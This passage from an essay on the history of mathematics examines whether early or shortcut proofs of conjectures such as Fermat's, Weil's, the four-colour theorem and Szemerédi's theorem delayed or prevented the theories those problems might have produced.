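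Kummer also had a repair. In the small example, it amounts to supposing that there are further factors P, Q and R with 2 = P², 3 = QR, 1 + √−5 = PQ and 1 − √−5 = PR. Both factorisations of 6 are then P²QR, grouped differently. P, Q and R are ideal numbers. They do not exist in the system, but a definite test determines whether each one divides a given number. For example, R divides a + b√−5 exactly when 3 divides a + b. This test replaces √−5 by 1, which is valid for remainders on division by 3 because 1² and −5 leave the same remainder. Richard Dedekind later replaced each ideal number by the set of actual numbers that it divides, which he called an ideal.

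Ideal numbers also explain the trouble with squares, because 2 + √−5 is R², the square of an ideal number that is not an actual number. Kummer called a prime exponent p regular if this never happens with pth powers, meaning that an ideal number is an actual number whenever its pth power is. He proved Fermat's last theorem for regular exponents. Only eight primes below 164 are irregular. By 1857 Kummer had treated the first three (37, 59 and 67) separately, which covered every exponent under 100, though later mathematicians had to correct some mistakes.

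### What Kummer was after

In 1900 David Hilbert told the International Congress of Mathematicians that Fermat's problem had led Kummer to ideal numbers. Historians no longer believe this in its simple form. In *The background of Kummer's proof of Fermat's last theorem for regular primes* (1975), Edwards questioned the story that the proof grew out of an earlier, fallacious one. He later printed the full text of a paper that Kummer had submitted and withdrawn in 1844 (*Postscript to "The background of Kummer's proof"*, 1977). According to Lemmermeyer's *Jacobi and Kummer's Ideal Numbers*, Kummer made his early mistake about unique factorisation while studying how certain primes split in larger number systems, not while trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem.

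Kummer's main interest was reciprocity. For two odd primes p and q, one can ask whether some square leaves the same remainder as p on division by q. By the law of quadratic reciprocity, swapping p and q changes the answer exactly when both primes leave remainder 3 on division by 4. Kummer wanted similar laws for higher powers, and their natural setting is the number systems built from r. He told Liouville that Fermat's last theorem was "a curiosity in number theory, rather than a major item". Corry counts two fairly short articles in which Kummer applied ideal numbers to the theorem, compared with a long list of dense papers on higher reciprocity between 1844 and 1859.

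The dates are consistent with ideal numbers having come from work on reciprocity rather than on Fermat's theorem. When Kummer announced ideal numbers in 1845, he named several subjects in which they were important, including power residues but not Fermat's theorem. He told his former pupil Leopold Kronecker about his proof of Fermat's theorem for certain exponents on 2 April 1847, and said it was only three days old. The trick of replacing a root by an ordinary number also came from reciprocity, since Lemmermeyer traces it to lectures that Carl Jacobi gave in 1836/37.

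However, Kronecker, who became Kummer's closest friend, wrote that Fermat's theorem had been the chief stimulus for Kummer's work. Lemmermeyer takes this seriously and finds it hard to believe that Dirichlet, who had proved the theorem for exponents 5 and 14, never told Kummer of the application to Fermat's theorem. Kummer may have kept quiet until he had a proof. Still, Lemmermeyer concludes that the theorem apparently played no decisive part in Kummer's work before Liouville's inquiries of March 1847.

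### If Fermat had been right about the margin

If somebody had found a short proof of Fermat's last theorem in 1830, Kummer would still have wanted the reciprocity laws, and he would have met the same failure of unique factorisation while looking for them. In 1816 Gauss had already written to a friend that he could easily set down "a multitude of such propositions", and that he expected Fermat's to be one of the less interesting corollaries of a larger theory of numbers. After an early proof, mathematicians would probably still have developed the theory of ideals, but without the notion of a regular prime, at least for a while.

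Gauss's theory of quadratic forms, which dates from 1801, offered another route to the theory. Kummer and Kronecker both knew that it was essentially equivalent to ideal numbers for numbers like a + b√−5. This is evidence against the premise that nobody would find the by-product elsewhere, but it is weaker than it first appears, because mathematicians may not see a reason to translate an idea that already exists in another form. Nobody wrote out the theory of ideals for those numbers until Dedekind did so in 1871, seventy years after Gauss's work.

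The historians' finding changes which problem gets the credit, but the link between problems and theories remains, because reciprocity was a problem too. For large exponents, Kummer needed ideal primes even to state the general reciprocity law, so the concept comes close to being developmentally necessary in Hadari and Koberda's sense. A goal-directed search could not have taken on this task, because Kummer had to find the statement as part of the work.

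Reciprocity also provides some of the best evidence that different proofs of the same theorem can lead to different discoveries. Gauss gave eight proofs of the quadratic law, and Corry explains that he was hoping for one that would extend to higher powers. The fourth and sixth used what are now called Gauss sums, which proved to be the key to the higher laws. Had he stopped at the first proof, he would have had the theorem without that tool. He kept looking for proofs long after he had settled the question. The fourth premise would not lead us to expect this of a mathematician who cared only about whether the theorem was true.

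### The route through modularity

Andrew Wiles proved Fermat's last theorem in 1994 using elliptic curves rather than Kummer's criteria for exponents. Elliptic curves are given by equations of the form y² = a cubic in x. In the 1950s, Yutaka Taniyama and Goro Shimura had conjectured that every such curve with rational coefficients is modular. Roughly, this means that the coefficients of a single, highly symmetric function determine how many solutions the equation has modulo each prime.

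The link to Fermat came in the 1980s, when Gerhard Frey observed that if aᵖ + bᵖ = cᵖ had a solution, the curve y² = x(x − aᵖ)(x + bᵖ) would have very strange properties. Kenneth Ribet then proved that such a curve could not be modular. Wiles, with Richard Taylor's help on the last step, showed that every curve in a class that includes Frey's is modular, so the solution can't exist. Mathematicians had extended the method to all elliptic curves over the rational numbers by 2001.

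Taniyama and Shimura did not need Fermat's last theorem to form their modularity conjecture, but Wiles worked on it because he had wanted to prove Fermat's last theorem since childhood. An earlier proof of the theorem by other means would have removed his reason for spending years on modularity in seclusion. Number theorists had plenty of other reasons to want the modularity result, so it is plausible that its proof would have been delayed, but not that it would never have been found.

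### What Weil conjectured

The Weil conjectures are about counting solutions of equations in finite number systems. Take y² = x³ − x, and let x and y be remainders on division by 5. Trying all the cases gives 7 solutions, and geometers add one "point at infinity", which makes 8. The five remainders form a field, a system in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide, and there are larger fields with 25, 125 and in general 5ᵏ elements that contain it. Let Nₖ be the number of solutions in the field with 5ᵏ elements, again with the extra point. Then

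Nₖ = 5ᵏ + 1 − αᵏ − βᵏ, where α = −1 + 2i and β = −1 − 2i.

For k = 1 this is 5 + 1 + 2 = 8, and for k = 2 it is 25 + 1 + 6 = 32. Two complex numbers thus determine every count. Both have absolute value √5, so Nₖ is always within 2 × 5^(k/2) of 5ᵏ + 1.

This bound is a form of the Riemann hypothesis. One packs the counts into a zeta function,

Z(T) = exp(N₁T + N₂T²/2 + N₃T³/3 + …) = (1 − αT)(1 − βT) / ((1 − T)(1 − 5T)),

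and substitutes T = 5⁻ˢ. The function is zero when 5ˢ equals α or β, and since these have absolute value √5, the real part of s is then exactly ½. The original hypothesis, which an AI system helped to prove in 2026, puts the nontrivial zeros of Riemann's zeta function on the same line.

André Weil proved the corresponding statement for all curves in the 1940s. In 1949 he conjectured a version for smooth shapes of any dimension d, defined by polynomial equations over a field with q elements. The zeta function should be a quotient of two polynomials and have a certain symmetry. The numbers that play the part of α and β should have absolute value q^(i/2), with i a whole number from 0 to 2d. And there should be as many of them for each i as the corresponding complex shape has i-dimensional holes. (The curve above corresponds to the surface of a doughnut, which has two independent loops, hence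 α and β.)

Weil expected holes to matter because topologists have a formula for the number of points that a map leaves in place. The formula uses the map's effect on cohomology, a set of algebraic objects that record a shape's holes. The solutions in the field with qᵏ elements are exactly the points that stay in place when one raises every coordinate to the power qᵏ. But Weil lacked a cohomology that worked over finite fields. Grothendieck worked with Michael Artin to build one, called étale cohomology, using suggestions from Jean-Pierre Serre. It yielded all of Weil's conjectures except the statement about absolute values.

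Bernard Dwork had already proved in 1960 that the zeta function is a quotient of polynomials, by quite different methods that used no such cohomology. His proof was a shortcut to part of the goal, but nobody stopped working because of it, since the hardest part was still open.

### Grothendieck's plan and Deligne's proof

For the hardest part, Grothendieck wanted to generalise an argument based on positivity. In the example, let F be the map that raises both coordinates to the fifth power. For whole numbers m and n, not both zero, m + nF is a map from the curve to itself. Its degree, roughly the number of points it sends to the same place, is m² − 2mn + 5n². A degree is never negative, so the equation t² + 2t + 5 = 0, whose roots are α and β, can't have two different real roots. Therefore α and β are complex conjugates with product 5, and each has absolute value √5.

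In higher dimensions the place of such maps is taken by algebraic cycles, which are combinations of smaller shapes that polynomial equations cut out of the given one. Grothendieck's standard conjecture of Hodge type is that a certain way of intersecting a cycle with itself always gives a positive number. In the form given by Harashita (2026), in *An explicit form of the standard conjecture of Hodge type*, it is the inequality

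(−1)ⁱ deg(x · x · Lⁿ⁻²ⁱ) > 0

for every nonzero primitive cycle class x of codimension i in a shape of dimension n, with 2i ≤ n. L stands for a slice by a hyperplane, and x is primitive if one more slice would make the product x · Lⁿ⁻²ⁱ vanish. A companion conjecture, of Lefschetz type, is that certain operations on cohomology themselves come from algebraic cycles. Together the two would have given the last of Weil's conjectures.

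Grothendieck wrote, in a passage quoted in *Motive Theory Hidden in Karaji-Pascal Triangle* (2026), that these conjectures would also form the basis of a theory of motives, and that proving them was, along with one other problem, "the most urgent task in algebraic geometry". A motive is supposed to be the common source of the different cohomologies that one can attach to the same equations.

Deligne's proof, published in 1974, used étale cohomology throughout but not the standard conjectures. He cut the shape into a family of slices and adapted an idea that Robert Rankin had used for modular forms. This gave a slightly weaker bound than he needed, |α| ≤ q^((d+1)/2) for the numbers α attached to the middle dimension d. He then applied the same bound to the product of k copies of the shape, where αᵏ appears and the dimension is kd. This gave |α|ᵏ ≤ q^((kd+1)/2), and taking kth roots gives |α|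 ≤ q^(d/2 + 1/(2k)). As k grows, 1/(2k) tends to 0, so |α| ≤ q^(d/2). A symmetry gives the opposite inequality.

Deligne's essay *Quelques idées maîtresses de l'œuvre de A. Grothendieck* opens with Grothendieck's comparison of two extreme approaches to proving a theorem. One is to crack it like a hard nut, with hammer and chisel. The other is to soak the nut until the shell softens and opens almost by itself. The standard conjectures belonged to the second approach. In *Récoltes et Semailles*, his long memoir from the 1980s, Grothendieck complained of "abandoned construction sites" and accused his former students, Deligne above all, of burying the theory of motives. He still called the motive the most fascinating of his discoveries (quoted in Baez 2023, *Motivating Motives*).

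### The standard conjectures in 2026

Baez writes elsewhere that Deligne's proof "sidestepped these questions", and most of them are still open. Over the complex numbers, the positivity statement follows from classical theory, but the conjecture of Lefschetz type is still unproved in general, according to *Incidence equivalence, a survey* (2026). Over finite fields, positivity is also open in general. Harashita lists the known cases, which include surfaces and abelian fourfolds. (An abelian variety is a higher-dimensional analogue of an elliptic curve.) Giuseppe Ancona proved the fourfold case in 2021. In *The Tate conjecture for powers of abelian fourfolds* (2026), Li combines Ancona's result with a theorem Matt Broe proved this year, and states that the Lefschetz, Künneth and Hodge standard conjectures all hold for abelian varieties of dimension up to four in positive characteristic.

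Mathematicians still work on the subject. Besides the papers by Broe, Li and Harashita, *Standard conjecture of Hodge type for powers of abelian varieties* (2025) and *The Tate conjecture for abelian fourfolds* (2026) appeared between October 2025 and November 2026. Harashita's paper is also a small example of how a second proof can be useful. Others had already used the symmetries of a finite group to prove positivity for the Hermitian varieties he studies. His elementary argument gives new information, which the symmetry argument could not provide, about which multiples of a cycle are combinations of linear subspaces.

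A proof of the Hodge conjecture, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, could quickly change the status of the standard conjectures. It would imply the remaining ones over the complex numbers, but not in general those over finite fields. In September, Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Is Close To Solving Another Millennium Prize Math Problem* that the company was near a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026), dated 4 December, mentions announced solutions of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis, but none of the Hodge conjecture.

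Meanwhile, mathematicians have built much of the theory of motives without a proof of the standard conjectures. In 1982 Deligne proved a theorem that made it possible to define motives for abelian varieties in characteristic zero. Uwe Jannsen later showed, without assuming the standard conjectures, that one important category of motives has the simple structure the conjectures were meant to guarantee, and Vladimir Voevodsky developed a different kind of category. James Milne's *Abelian motives and Shimura varieties in nonzero characteristic* (2025) proposes a weaker theory that mathematicians could prove. He writes that mathematicians consider the Hodge, Tate and standard conjectures "beyond reach", and that the conjectures may even be wrong as currently formulated.

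### Loss, delay or neither

Deligne's shortcut did not prevent the development of étale cohomology, which he needed himself, or the idea of a motive, which Grothendieck had described to Serre in 1964. It may have prevented a proof of the standard conjectures and the fuller theory that would rest on it. In the terms used earlier, b, the actual date of that proof, is later than 2026. The shortcut has prevented the proof so far only if a, the date on which mathematicians would have found it without the shortcut, is 2026 or earlier.

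There is little sign that the standard conjectures remain open because Deligne's proof of Weil's conjectures reduced interest in them. Yuri Manin, who learned about motives from Grothendieck in person in 1967, wrote of "half a century of vain efforts" on the standard conjectures (*Forgotten Motives*, 2014). Since people kept trying, lack of interest can't be the whole explanation. The complex numbers offer a rough comparison. Deligne's proof took away less of the reason for studying the standard conjectures there, because Weil's conjectures concern finite fields, yet the Lefschetz conjecture remains unproved over the complex numbers too. The comparison is imperfect because the same people worked on both cases.

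A delay in the theory of motives is more plausible. By Grothendieck's account, the subject was hardly discussed from 1970 until a 1982 volume revived it. But he left his institute in 1970 and soon withdrew from the mathematical community, some years before Deligne's proof appeared. His departure explains the silence at least as well as the proof, which removed the programme's main goal. His account may also be biased, because he felt wronged.

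Deligne's theorem settled a 1916 conjecture of Srinivasa Ramanujan about the size of certain coefficients, and it gave number theorists sharp estimates for sums they use constantly. If mathematicians had insisted on proving the standard conjectures first, they might still not have these results. On this evidence, Deligne's shortcut brought a large gain and no demonstrable loss, though perhaps some delay. But Deligne knew the longer route intimately and went on to develop parts of it, which limits how far the case applies to a solver with no further interest in the field.

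### The conjectures nobody remembers

Both stories come from a biased sample. Milne (2015), in *The Riemann Hypothesis over Finite Fields*, credits the Weil conjectures with driving much of the progress in algebraic and arithmetic geometry in the following decades, and people tell their history because of that progress. They rarely write histories of conjectures that led to nothing. Suppose, with invented figures, that 50 of 1,000 conjectures lead to an important theory, and that people remember 80% of these but only 2% of the rest. They will remember 40 conjectures that led to an important theory and 19 that didn't. Anyone who judges from the remembered cases will think that about two in three conjectures lead to important theories, when only one in twenty does.

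Fermat's last theorem has a forgotten sibling that shows the difference. Leonhard Euler suggested that just as a cube is never the sum of two cubes, a fourth power is never the sum of three fourth powers, a fifth power never the sum of four fifth powers, and so on. In 1966 Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found by computer that

27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵,

and reported it in a paper of two sentences. Noam Elkies disposed of fourth powers in 1988 with the help of elliptic curves, so the problem was not entirely sterile, but no branch of mathematics grew out of it. In 1800 it would have been hard to say which of the two statements had the richer future.

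Even for a famous conjecture, most work produces little new mathematics. Leonard Dickson's history of number theory, from the early 1920s, lists about 240 publications on Fermat's last theorem after Kummer. Corry describes most of them as very short and mathematically unsophisticated, and many as trivial or wrong. He also finds that few number theorists followed up Kummer's method for the theorem in the decades after its publication. The Clay Mathematics Institute writes that the innovations needed for its prize problems typically reach far beyond the problems. That may be true of problems that a committee of experts picked for their depth, but it is weak evidence about conjectures in general.

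The bias also works in the other direction. If someone settled a conjecture early by a method that led nowhere else, and a theory went undiscovered as a result, nobody would have reason to see the conjecture as a missed opportunity. Famous successes make problems seem to produce theories more often than they do, while the cases that matter to the argument, in which a theory was missed, are almost never recorded. A fairer test would follow every problem on a list drawn up before the outcomes were known, such as the 23 that Hilbert published in 1900. That list excludes Fermat's last theorem, although Hilbert praised it in his introduction.

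## History: what happened to fields after their problems were solved

If the fourth premise is right, researchers explore other routes to a conjecture less once somebody has settled it. Deligne's shortcut is weak evidence, because people kept working on the standard conjectures without much success. Four other cases are more informative. Specialists left the theory of foliations in the 1970s after William Thurston solved its main problems, although much remained to do. The opposite happened with Szemerédi's theorem, where three more proofs followed the first and each started new research. The other two cases are the four-colour theorem, whose proof hardly anyone could read, and the finite-field Kakeya problem, whose proof fits on a page.

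### Foliations

A foliation fills a space with layers, called leaves, that lie side by side without crossing. Parallel circles form a foliation of the surface of a doughnut, but the surface of a ball has no foliation by curves. Circles of latitude shrink to points at the poles, and every other arrangement of curves also fails somewhere. The theory began with Georges Reeb's 1948 thesis, which described a foliation of the three-dimensional sphere and so answered a question Heinz Hopf had asked in 1935. By the early 1970s foliations were a popular research topic, with a strong group at Orsay, near Paris.

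Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019), in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics*, write that Thurston then solved all the major open problems on foliations within four or five years. Claude Godbillon and Jacques Vey, for example, had found a way in 1971 to assign a number to certain foliations, but nobody knew whether it was ever nonzero. Robert Roussarie soon found a case where it was, and Thurston proved that it can take every real value. According to *A glimpse into Thurston's work* (2020), mathematicians before Thurston could construct foliations only on special spaces. In 1976 he published a general answer for foliations whose leaves have one dimension less than the space. A closed manifold (a finite space without edges that looks flat close up) has such a foliation exactly when its Euler characteristic is zero. For a surface divided into polygons, this is the number of corners minus the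 number of sides plus the number of polygons, which gives 0 for the surface of a doughnut and 2 for the surface of a ball.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston recalls that a "dramatic evacuation" of the field of foliations began within a couple of years. Mathematicians were advising each other not to go into it because Thurston was "cleaning it out", and some told him, as a compliment, that he was killing the field. Graduate students stopped studying foliations, and fairly soon Thurston turned to other interests too.

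William Thurston thought that mathematicians left foliation theory partly because his papers were hard to learn from, not because the subject had run out of questions. The papers drew on many areas of mathematics without explaining them, at a time when newcomers had no standard training to fall back on. They also contained cryptic remarks, such as that the Godbillon–Vey invariant measures the "helical wobble" of a foliation. He had also assumed that his colleagues wanted answers, when they wanted to understand the subject for themselves and needed to prove their own theorems to get credit.

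Laudenbach and Papadopoulos report that in the 1976 paper Thurston called for more work with the geometrical methods of his predecessors, because his own method made it hard to picture the foliations it produced. Few people took this up. Gaël Meigniez eventually returned to Thurston's ideas and proved, unexpectedly, that every closed connected manifold of dimension four or more with Euler characteristic zero has a foliation in which each leaf comes arbitrarily close to every point. Sergei Novikov had proved in 1965 that foliations of certain three-dimensional spaces must contain a leaf that closes up on itself, and Meigniez's result shows that nothing similar holds in higher dimensions. It came about four decades after Thurston's theorem. Some of that time is probably delay in the sense defined earlier, though nobody can say how soon a busier field would have found the result. Thurston thought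 that important developments in neighbouring areas would have come much sooner if people had stayed in the field.

People also stayed away because others were staying away, and a long delay requires this kind of feedback. Thurston remarks that most mathematicians have trouble staying excited about a subject without colleagues who share the excitement. But interest never fell to zero. *Problem List on Foliations and Diffeomorphism groups* (2025) includes a question that grew out of a conjecture Thurston published in 1986. David Gabai and Mehdi Yazdi showed that the conjecture is false, and Yazdi now asks whether a weaker version holds, which allows one to first replace the space with a larger one that wraps around it finitely many times.

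Some of the attention also moved from foliations to a better subject, Thurston's new theory of surfaces. In 1976–77 mathematicians at Orsay ran a seminar on it, which led to a book and, over the following years, to a series of doctoral theses. Mathematics as a whole may well have gained from this shift, even though it left fewer people working on foliations.

### How Thurston handled three-dimensional spaces

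In the mid-1970s Thurston conjectured that every three-dimensional manifold splits in a canonical way into pieces, each with one of eight kinds of geometry. This geometrization conjecture includes the Poincaré conjecture as a special case. Two or three years later he proved it for a large class called Haken manifolds. The proof surprised topologists, few of whom knew the hyperbolic geometry it relied on.

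This time Thurston put most of his effort into explaining the background. He sent course notes to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and went through the details with anyone willing to do the work. He deliberately did not rush to publish all his proofs, which left room for others to earn credit. They found further proofs of the Haken case, and Thurston writes that these helped to develop concepts that are interesting in themselves. He also predicted that a proof of the full conjecture would probably not extend his own. Grigori Perelman's 2002 proof did use a different method, studying how a space changes as its curvature evens out over time.

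Thurston worked in both fields within ten years, which makes this comparison closer to an experiment than most historical comparisons. But he changed both how he explained his work and how much room he left for others to earn credit, so their effects are hard to separate. The subjects also differed, and geometrization still had a famous open conjecture at its centre when he stopped.

Contact geometry is a third case. A contact structure on a three-dimensional space is a field of planes that twists so much that no surface can stay tangent to it. In 1971 Robert Lutz and Jean Martinet proved that every closed orientable three-dimensional manifold has one. Four years later Thurston and Horst Winkelnkemper gave a new proof, less than a page long, that relied on a theorem topologists already knew. Emmanuel Giroux later proved the much harder converse, that every contact structure arises from the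 kind of decomposition their proof used. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos describe the field as still extremely active in France, unlike foliations. So a powerful newcomer does not always drive others out of a field, and in this case the proof Thurston co-wrote was easy for others to read.

### A century of colouring maps

Francis Guthrie noticed in 1852, while colouring a map of the English counties, that four colours were enough, and wondered whether this was true of every map. Attempts to prove it were productive long before anyone succeeded. The most important idea came from a false proof that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. The map can be drawn as a graph, in which each country becomes a point and the points of neighbouring countries are joined. Suppose every point has a colour except one, whose four neighbours are, in order around it, red, blue, green and yellow. The red neighbour belongs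 to a chain of all the points that can be reached from it through red and green points only. If this chain does not include the green neighbour, swapping red and green along it turns the red neighbour green and frees red for the uncoloured point. If the chain does include the green neighbour, it forms a loop with the uncoloured point that separates the blue neighbour from the yellow one. No chain of blue and yellow points can then connect those two, so swapping blue and yellow along the chain that starts at the blue neighbour frees blue.

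Percy Heawood found in 1890 that Kempe's argument fails for a point with five neighbours, because the two colour swaps Kempe made there can interfere with each other. But *An update on the Four-Color Theorem* (Thomas, 1998) points out that the failed proofs had some value. Kempe's chains are enough to prove that five colours suffice, and Peter Tait's failed attempt in 1880 turned the question into an equivalent one about colouring the edges of a graph with three colours.

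Later attempts to prove the four-colour theorem produced more general tools. In 1912 George Birkhoff introduced a polynomial that counts the ways to colour a map with a given number of colours. It also has values at numbers that are not whole. The four-colour theorem is the statement that it is positive at 4, and William Tutte proved that it is positive at about 3.618 for graphs made entirely of triangles, which are the hardest to colour. Geelen (2017), in *Better than the Four Colour Theorem*, describes Tutte searching volumes of hand-drawn graphs for a pattern that might help. Hassler Whitney's work on the problem in the 1930s contributed to the theory of matroids, which generalise graphs and systems of linear equations.

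### The computer proof and what came after

Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four colour theorem in 1976, using a plan developed by Heinrich Heesch. They supposed that some maps need five colours and considered the smallest. They gave each point of its graph a charge of 6 minus the number of its neighbours. Euler's formula implies that these charges add up to 12. They then moved charge between nearby points by fixed rules, a technique called discharging. This keeps the total at 12, so at least one point ends up with a positive charge, and the rules ensure that a pattern from a fixed list appears near any such point. A computer checked that each pattern is reducible, meaning that one can colour a smaller map and use Kempe's swaps to extend the colouring to the original. The smallest counterexample therefore can't exist.

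Appel and Haken's proof used 1,476 patterns by Thomas's count, 487 discharging rules and about 1,200 hours of computer time. They themselves wrote that few mathematicians had read their papers in any detail. In 1993 Robertson, Sanders and two colleagues tried to read them. They report in *The Four-Colour Theorem* (1997) that they very soon gave up and decided it would be easier, and more fun, to construct their own proof on the same plan. This took a year and needed 633 patterns and 32 rules. Georges Gonthier later produced a version that a formal proof checker can verify, which Toft, in *Problem 2.1*, dates by a 2008 article.

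Robertson and colleagues returned to the four-colour theorem "mainly for our own peace of mind", because they weren't sure that it had been proved. A proof checked in Lean removes that motive. If AI systems had produced such a proof in 1976, mathematicians might have taken longer to find the simpler one, or might have needed a different reason to look for it.

Work on colouring moved on to more general questions after 1976, though without a count of papers or people it is unclear whether it shrank. Thomas's student Tom Fowler extended the 1990s proof to settle a 1977 conjecture about which maps have only one four-colouring, apart from renaming the colours. Robertson, Seymour and Thomas also made progress on Hugo Hadwiger's conjecture that t colours suffice for any graph that cannot be turned into t + 1 mutually joined points by deleting parts and merging neighbours. The case t = 4 is equivalent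 to the four-colour theorem. For t = 5, they showed that removing a single point from a smallest counterexample would make it planar. Four colours would then be enough for the planar part and a fifth for the removed point, so there is no counterexample. This last step uses the four-colour theorem but does not depend on how it was proved.

Other mathematicians found links between the four-colour theorem and distant subjects. The value of the vector product v₁ × v₂ × … × vₖ depends on where one puts the brackets. Louis Kauffman used the theorem to show that for any two ways of bracketing the product, one can choose each vector from the three standard unit vectors so that the two results are equal and not zero. He also proved that this statement is equivalent to the theorem.

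Fifty years after the first proof of the four colour theorem, the original method is still producing new mathematics. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues, 2026) proves that large maps can be simplified in many places, where earlier proofs guaranteed only one. The proof uses a list of more than 8,200 reducible patterns, which are the patterns that allow a map to be simplified. Its key finding is that these patterns also occur in flat regions, where all the charges cancel, and this may help with maps on other surfaces. The paper also gives a much faster way to find a colouring. For a map with n countries, the number of steps grows like n⁴ for Appel and Haken's method, n² for that of Robertson and colleagues, and n log n for the new one. Ignoring constant factors, a map with 1,000 countries would take a million million, a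 million and about ten thousand steps respectively.

No one has yet found a proof that avoids both discharging and a long computer check. This could be a case of foreclosure, or there may be no short proof to find.

### Four proofs of Szemerédi's theorem

In 1936 Paul Erdős and Pál Turán conjectured that any set with a positive share of the whole numbers contains arithmetic progressions of every length (5, 11, 17, 23, 29 is a progression of length five). Klaus Roth proved it for length three in 1953, and Endre Szemerédi proved it for all lengths in 1975. By the mid-2000s there were essentially four proofs, which Tao lists in *A quantitative ergodic theory proof of Szemerédi's theorem*.

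Szemerédi's own proof is a long and intricate combinatorial argument. Its most useful part is the regularity lemma, by which one can divide the points of any large graph into a limited number of groups so that the connections between most pairs of groups look random. People could use the lemma without reading the rest of the proof, and it became a standard tool in graph theory and computer science.

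Hillel Furstenberg found a second proof in 1977 by translating the problem into ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Instead of a set of numbers, he considered a region E of positive size μ(E) and a transformation T that moves points around without changing the size of any region. A progression of length k corresponds to a point that is in E at the start and again after n, 2n, …, (k − 1)n steps. Furstenberg proved that for some n such points make up a region of positive size:

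μ(E ∩ T⁻ⁿE ∩ T⁻²ⁿE ∩ … ∩ T⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ⁿE) > 0.

Tao calls this arguably the shortest of the four proofs but also the least elementary. It opened a field in which mathematicians use dynamics to find patterns in sets. In an early result from 1978, Furstenberg and Yitzhak Katznelson extended the theorem to higher dimensions, showing that any set with a positive share of the points of a grid contains an enlarged copy of every finite pattern, such as the corners of a square.

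Timothy Gowers returned to Roth's method, Fourier analysis, which breaks a set into regular waves. Waves detect an excess of progressions of length three but can miss one of length four. The reason is the identity

x² − 3(x + d)² + 3(x + 2d)² − (x + 3d)² = 0.

Ordinary Fourier analysis cannot distinguish the set of numbers n for which n²√2 is very close to a whole number from a random set. But if x, x + d and x + 2d belong to this set, the identity (x + 3d)² = x² − 3(x + d)² + 3(x + 2d)² forces (x + 3d)²√2 to be close to a whole number too, so the set has far more progressions of length four than a random one. Gowers therefore developed ways to measure such quadratic and higher patterns, which grew into higher-order Fourier analysis. His proof of Szemerédi's theorem, published in full in 2001, also gave the first reasonable bound for progressions of every length. It showed that a subset of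 the numbers up to N without a progression of length k has at most about N/(log log N)ᶜ members, where c is a small positive number that depends on k.

The hypergraph proof is easier to follow after seeing how a graph can encode a progression of length three. The graph has three groups of points labelled with whole numbers. A point x in the first group is joined to y in the second if y − x belongs to the set, y is joined to z in the third if z − y does, and x is joined to z if (z − x)/2 does. A triangle therefore gives three members of the set, y − x, (z − x)/2 and z − y. The middle one is the average of the other two, so they form a progression. Some triangles join x, x + a and x + 2a, which only gives the same number a three times. But no two of these triangles share an edge, so many edges must be removed to destroy them all. The regularity lemma implies that such a graph contains many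 more triangles, some of which give progressions of three different numbers.

Longer progressions require hypergraphs, whose links can join more than two points. Extending the regularity lemma to hypergraphs proved surprisingly delicate, as Tao describes in *What is good mathematics?* (2007), but several groups succeeded in the 2000s. Gowers's *Hypergraph regularity and the multidimensional Szemerédi theorem* (2007) used the method to give the first combinatorial proof of the higher-dimensional theorem, almost thirty years after the ergodic proof.

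The best-known result of this work is Ben Green and Terence Tao's 2004 proof that the primes contain arithmetic progressions of every length. Szemerédi's theorem doesn't apply to the primes directly, because they don't make up a positive share of the whole numbers. About 7.8% of the numbers up to a million are prime and 5.1% up to a billion, and the share keeps falling towards zero. Green and Tao placed them inside a larger set in which the primes do make up a positive share, and showed that the theorem still applies there because the larger set behaves randomly enough. They could use the theorem without relying on any particular proof of it. But they measured randomness with Gowers's tools, and modelled the step that separates structure from randomness on Furstenberg's argument. Those tools and that argument came after Szemerédi's 1975 proof, so Green and Tao would not have had them if everyone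 had stopped there.

This is the strongest evidence against the fourth premise. Furstenberg's proof came two years after the first, so the prize for the conjecture was hardly the only reason to work on it. Tao writes that the Fourier route had not progressed significantly between Roth and Gowers, although the conjecture was still open for about two decades of that period. The open problem had not been enough to bring people to that route, and Gowers took it up after the conjecture had been proved.

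However, mathematicians had good reason to look for another proof. Szemerédi's proof gave almost no useful information about how large a set without arithmetic progressions can be, and Erdős had made a stronger conjecture that would cover the primes.

### A short proof of the finite-field Kakeya problem

A Kakeya set in the plane or in space contains a line segment of length one in every direction. Abram Besicovitch showed in the 1920s that such a set in the plane can have area zero. The Kakeya conjecture says that these sets must still have the full dimension of the space they lie in. In 1999 Thomas Wolff suggested a simpler model that replaces ordinary numbers with a field F with q elements. Space then consists of the qⁿ points with n coordinates in F, and a Kakeya set is one that contains a whole line in every direction. Wolff asked whether such a set must contain at least a fixed share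 of all the points, where the share may depend on n but not on q.

The best methods came from additive combinatorics and gave a much weaker bound. Dvir's survey *Incidence Theorems and Their Applications* (2012) includes one argument that shows only that K has at least about q^(4n/7) points. *On the size of Kakeya sets in finite fields* (Dvir, 2008) answered Wolff's question with an argument five journal pages long. With a suggestion from Noga Alon and Terence Tao included, the argument works as follows.

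1. A polynomial in n variables with degree at most q − 1 has C(q + n − 1, n) coefficients, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things out of a. Suppose that K has fewer points than this. Requiring the polynomial to be zero at every point of K gives one linear equation per point. There are fewer equations than coefficients, so some polynomial P that isn't identically zero satisfies them all.
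2. For any direction v, K contains a line of points y + tv. Along this line, P is a polynomial in t with degree at most q − 1, but it is zero for all q values of t. All its coefficients must then be zero.
3. If P has degree d, the coefficient of tᵈ is P_d(v), where P_d consists of the terms of P with degree d. So P_d is zero in every direction. A polynomial with degree below q can be zero everywhere only if all its coefficients are zero, but P_d contains the leading terms of P, which are not. This is a contradiction.

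K therefore has at least C(q + n − 1, n) points, which is more than qⁿ/n!. With q = 5 and n = 2, any Kakeya set must contain at least 15 of the 25 points.

Others soon took up the method. Within five months, *Improved lower bound on the size of Kakeya sets over finite fields* (Saraf and Sudan, 2008) replaced the factor 1/n! with one that shrinks much more slowly as n grows, by requiring the polynomial to vanish several times over at each point. A year after Dvir's paper, *The Kakeya set and maximal conjectures for algebraic varieties over finite fields* (Ellenberg, Oberlin and Tao, 2009) used the method to prove a stronger conjecture about the same model. Dvir and three co-authors also applied it to mergers, which computer scientists use to combine several sources of randomness when they don't know which one is good.

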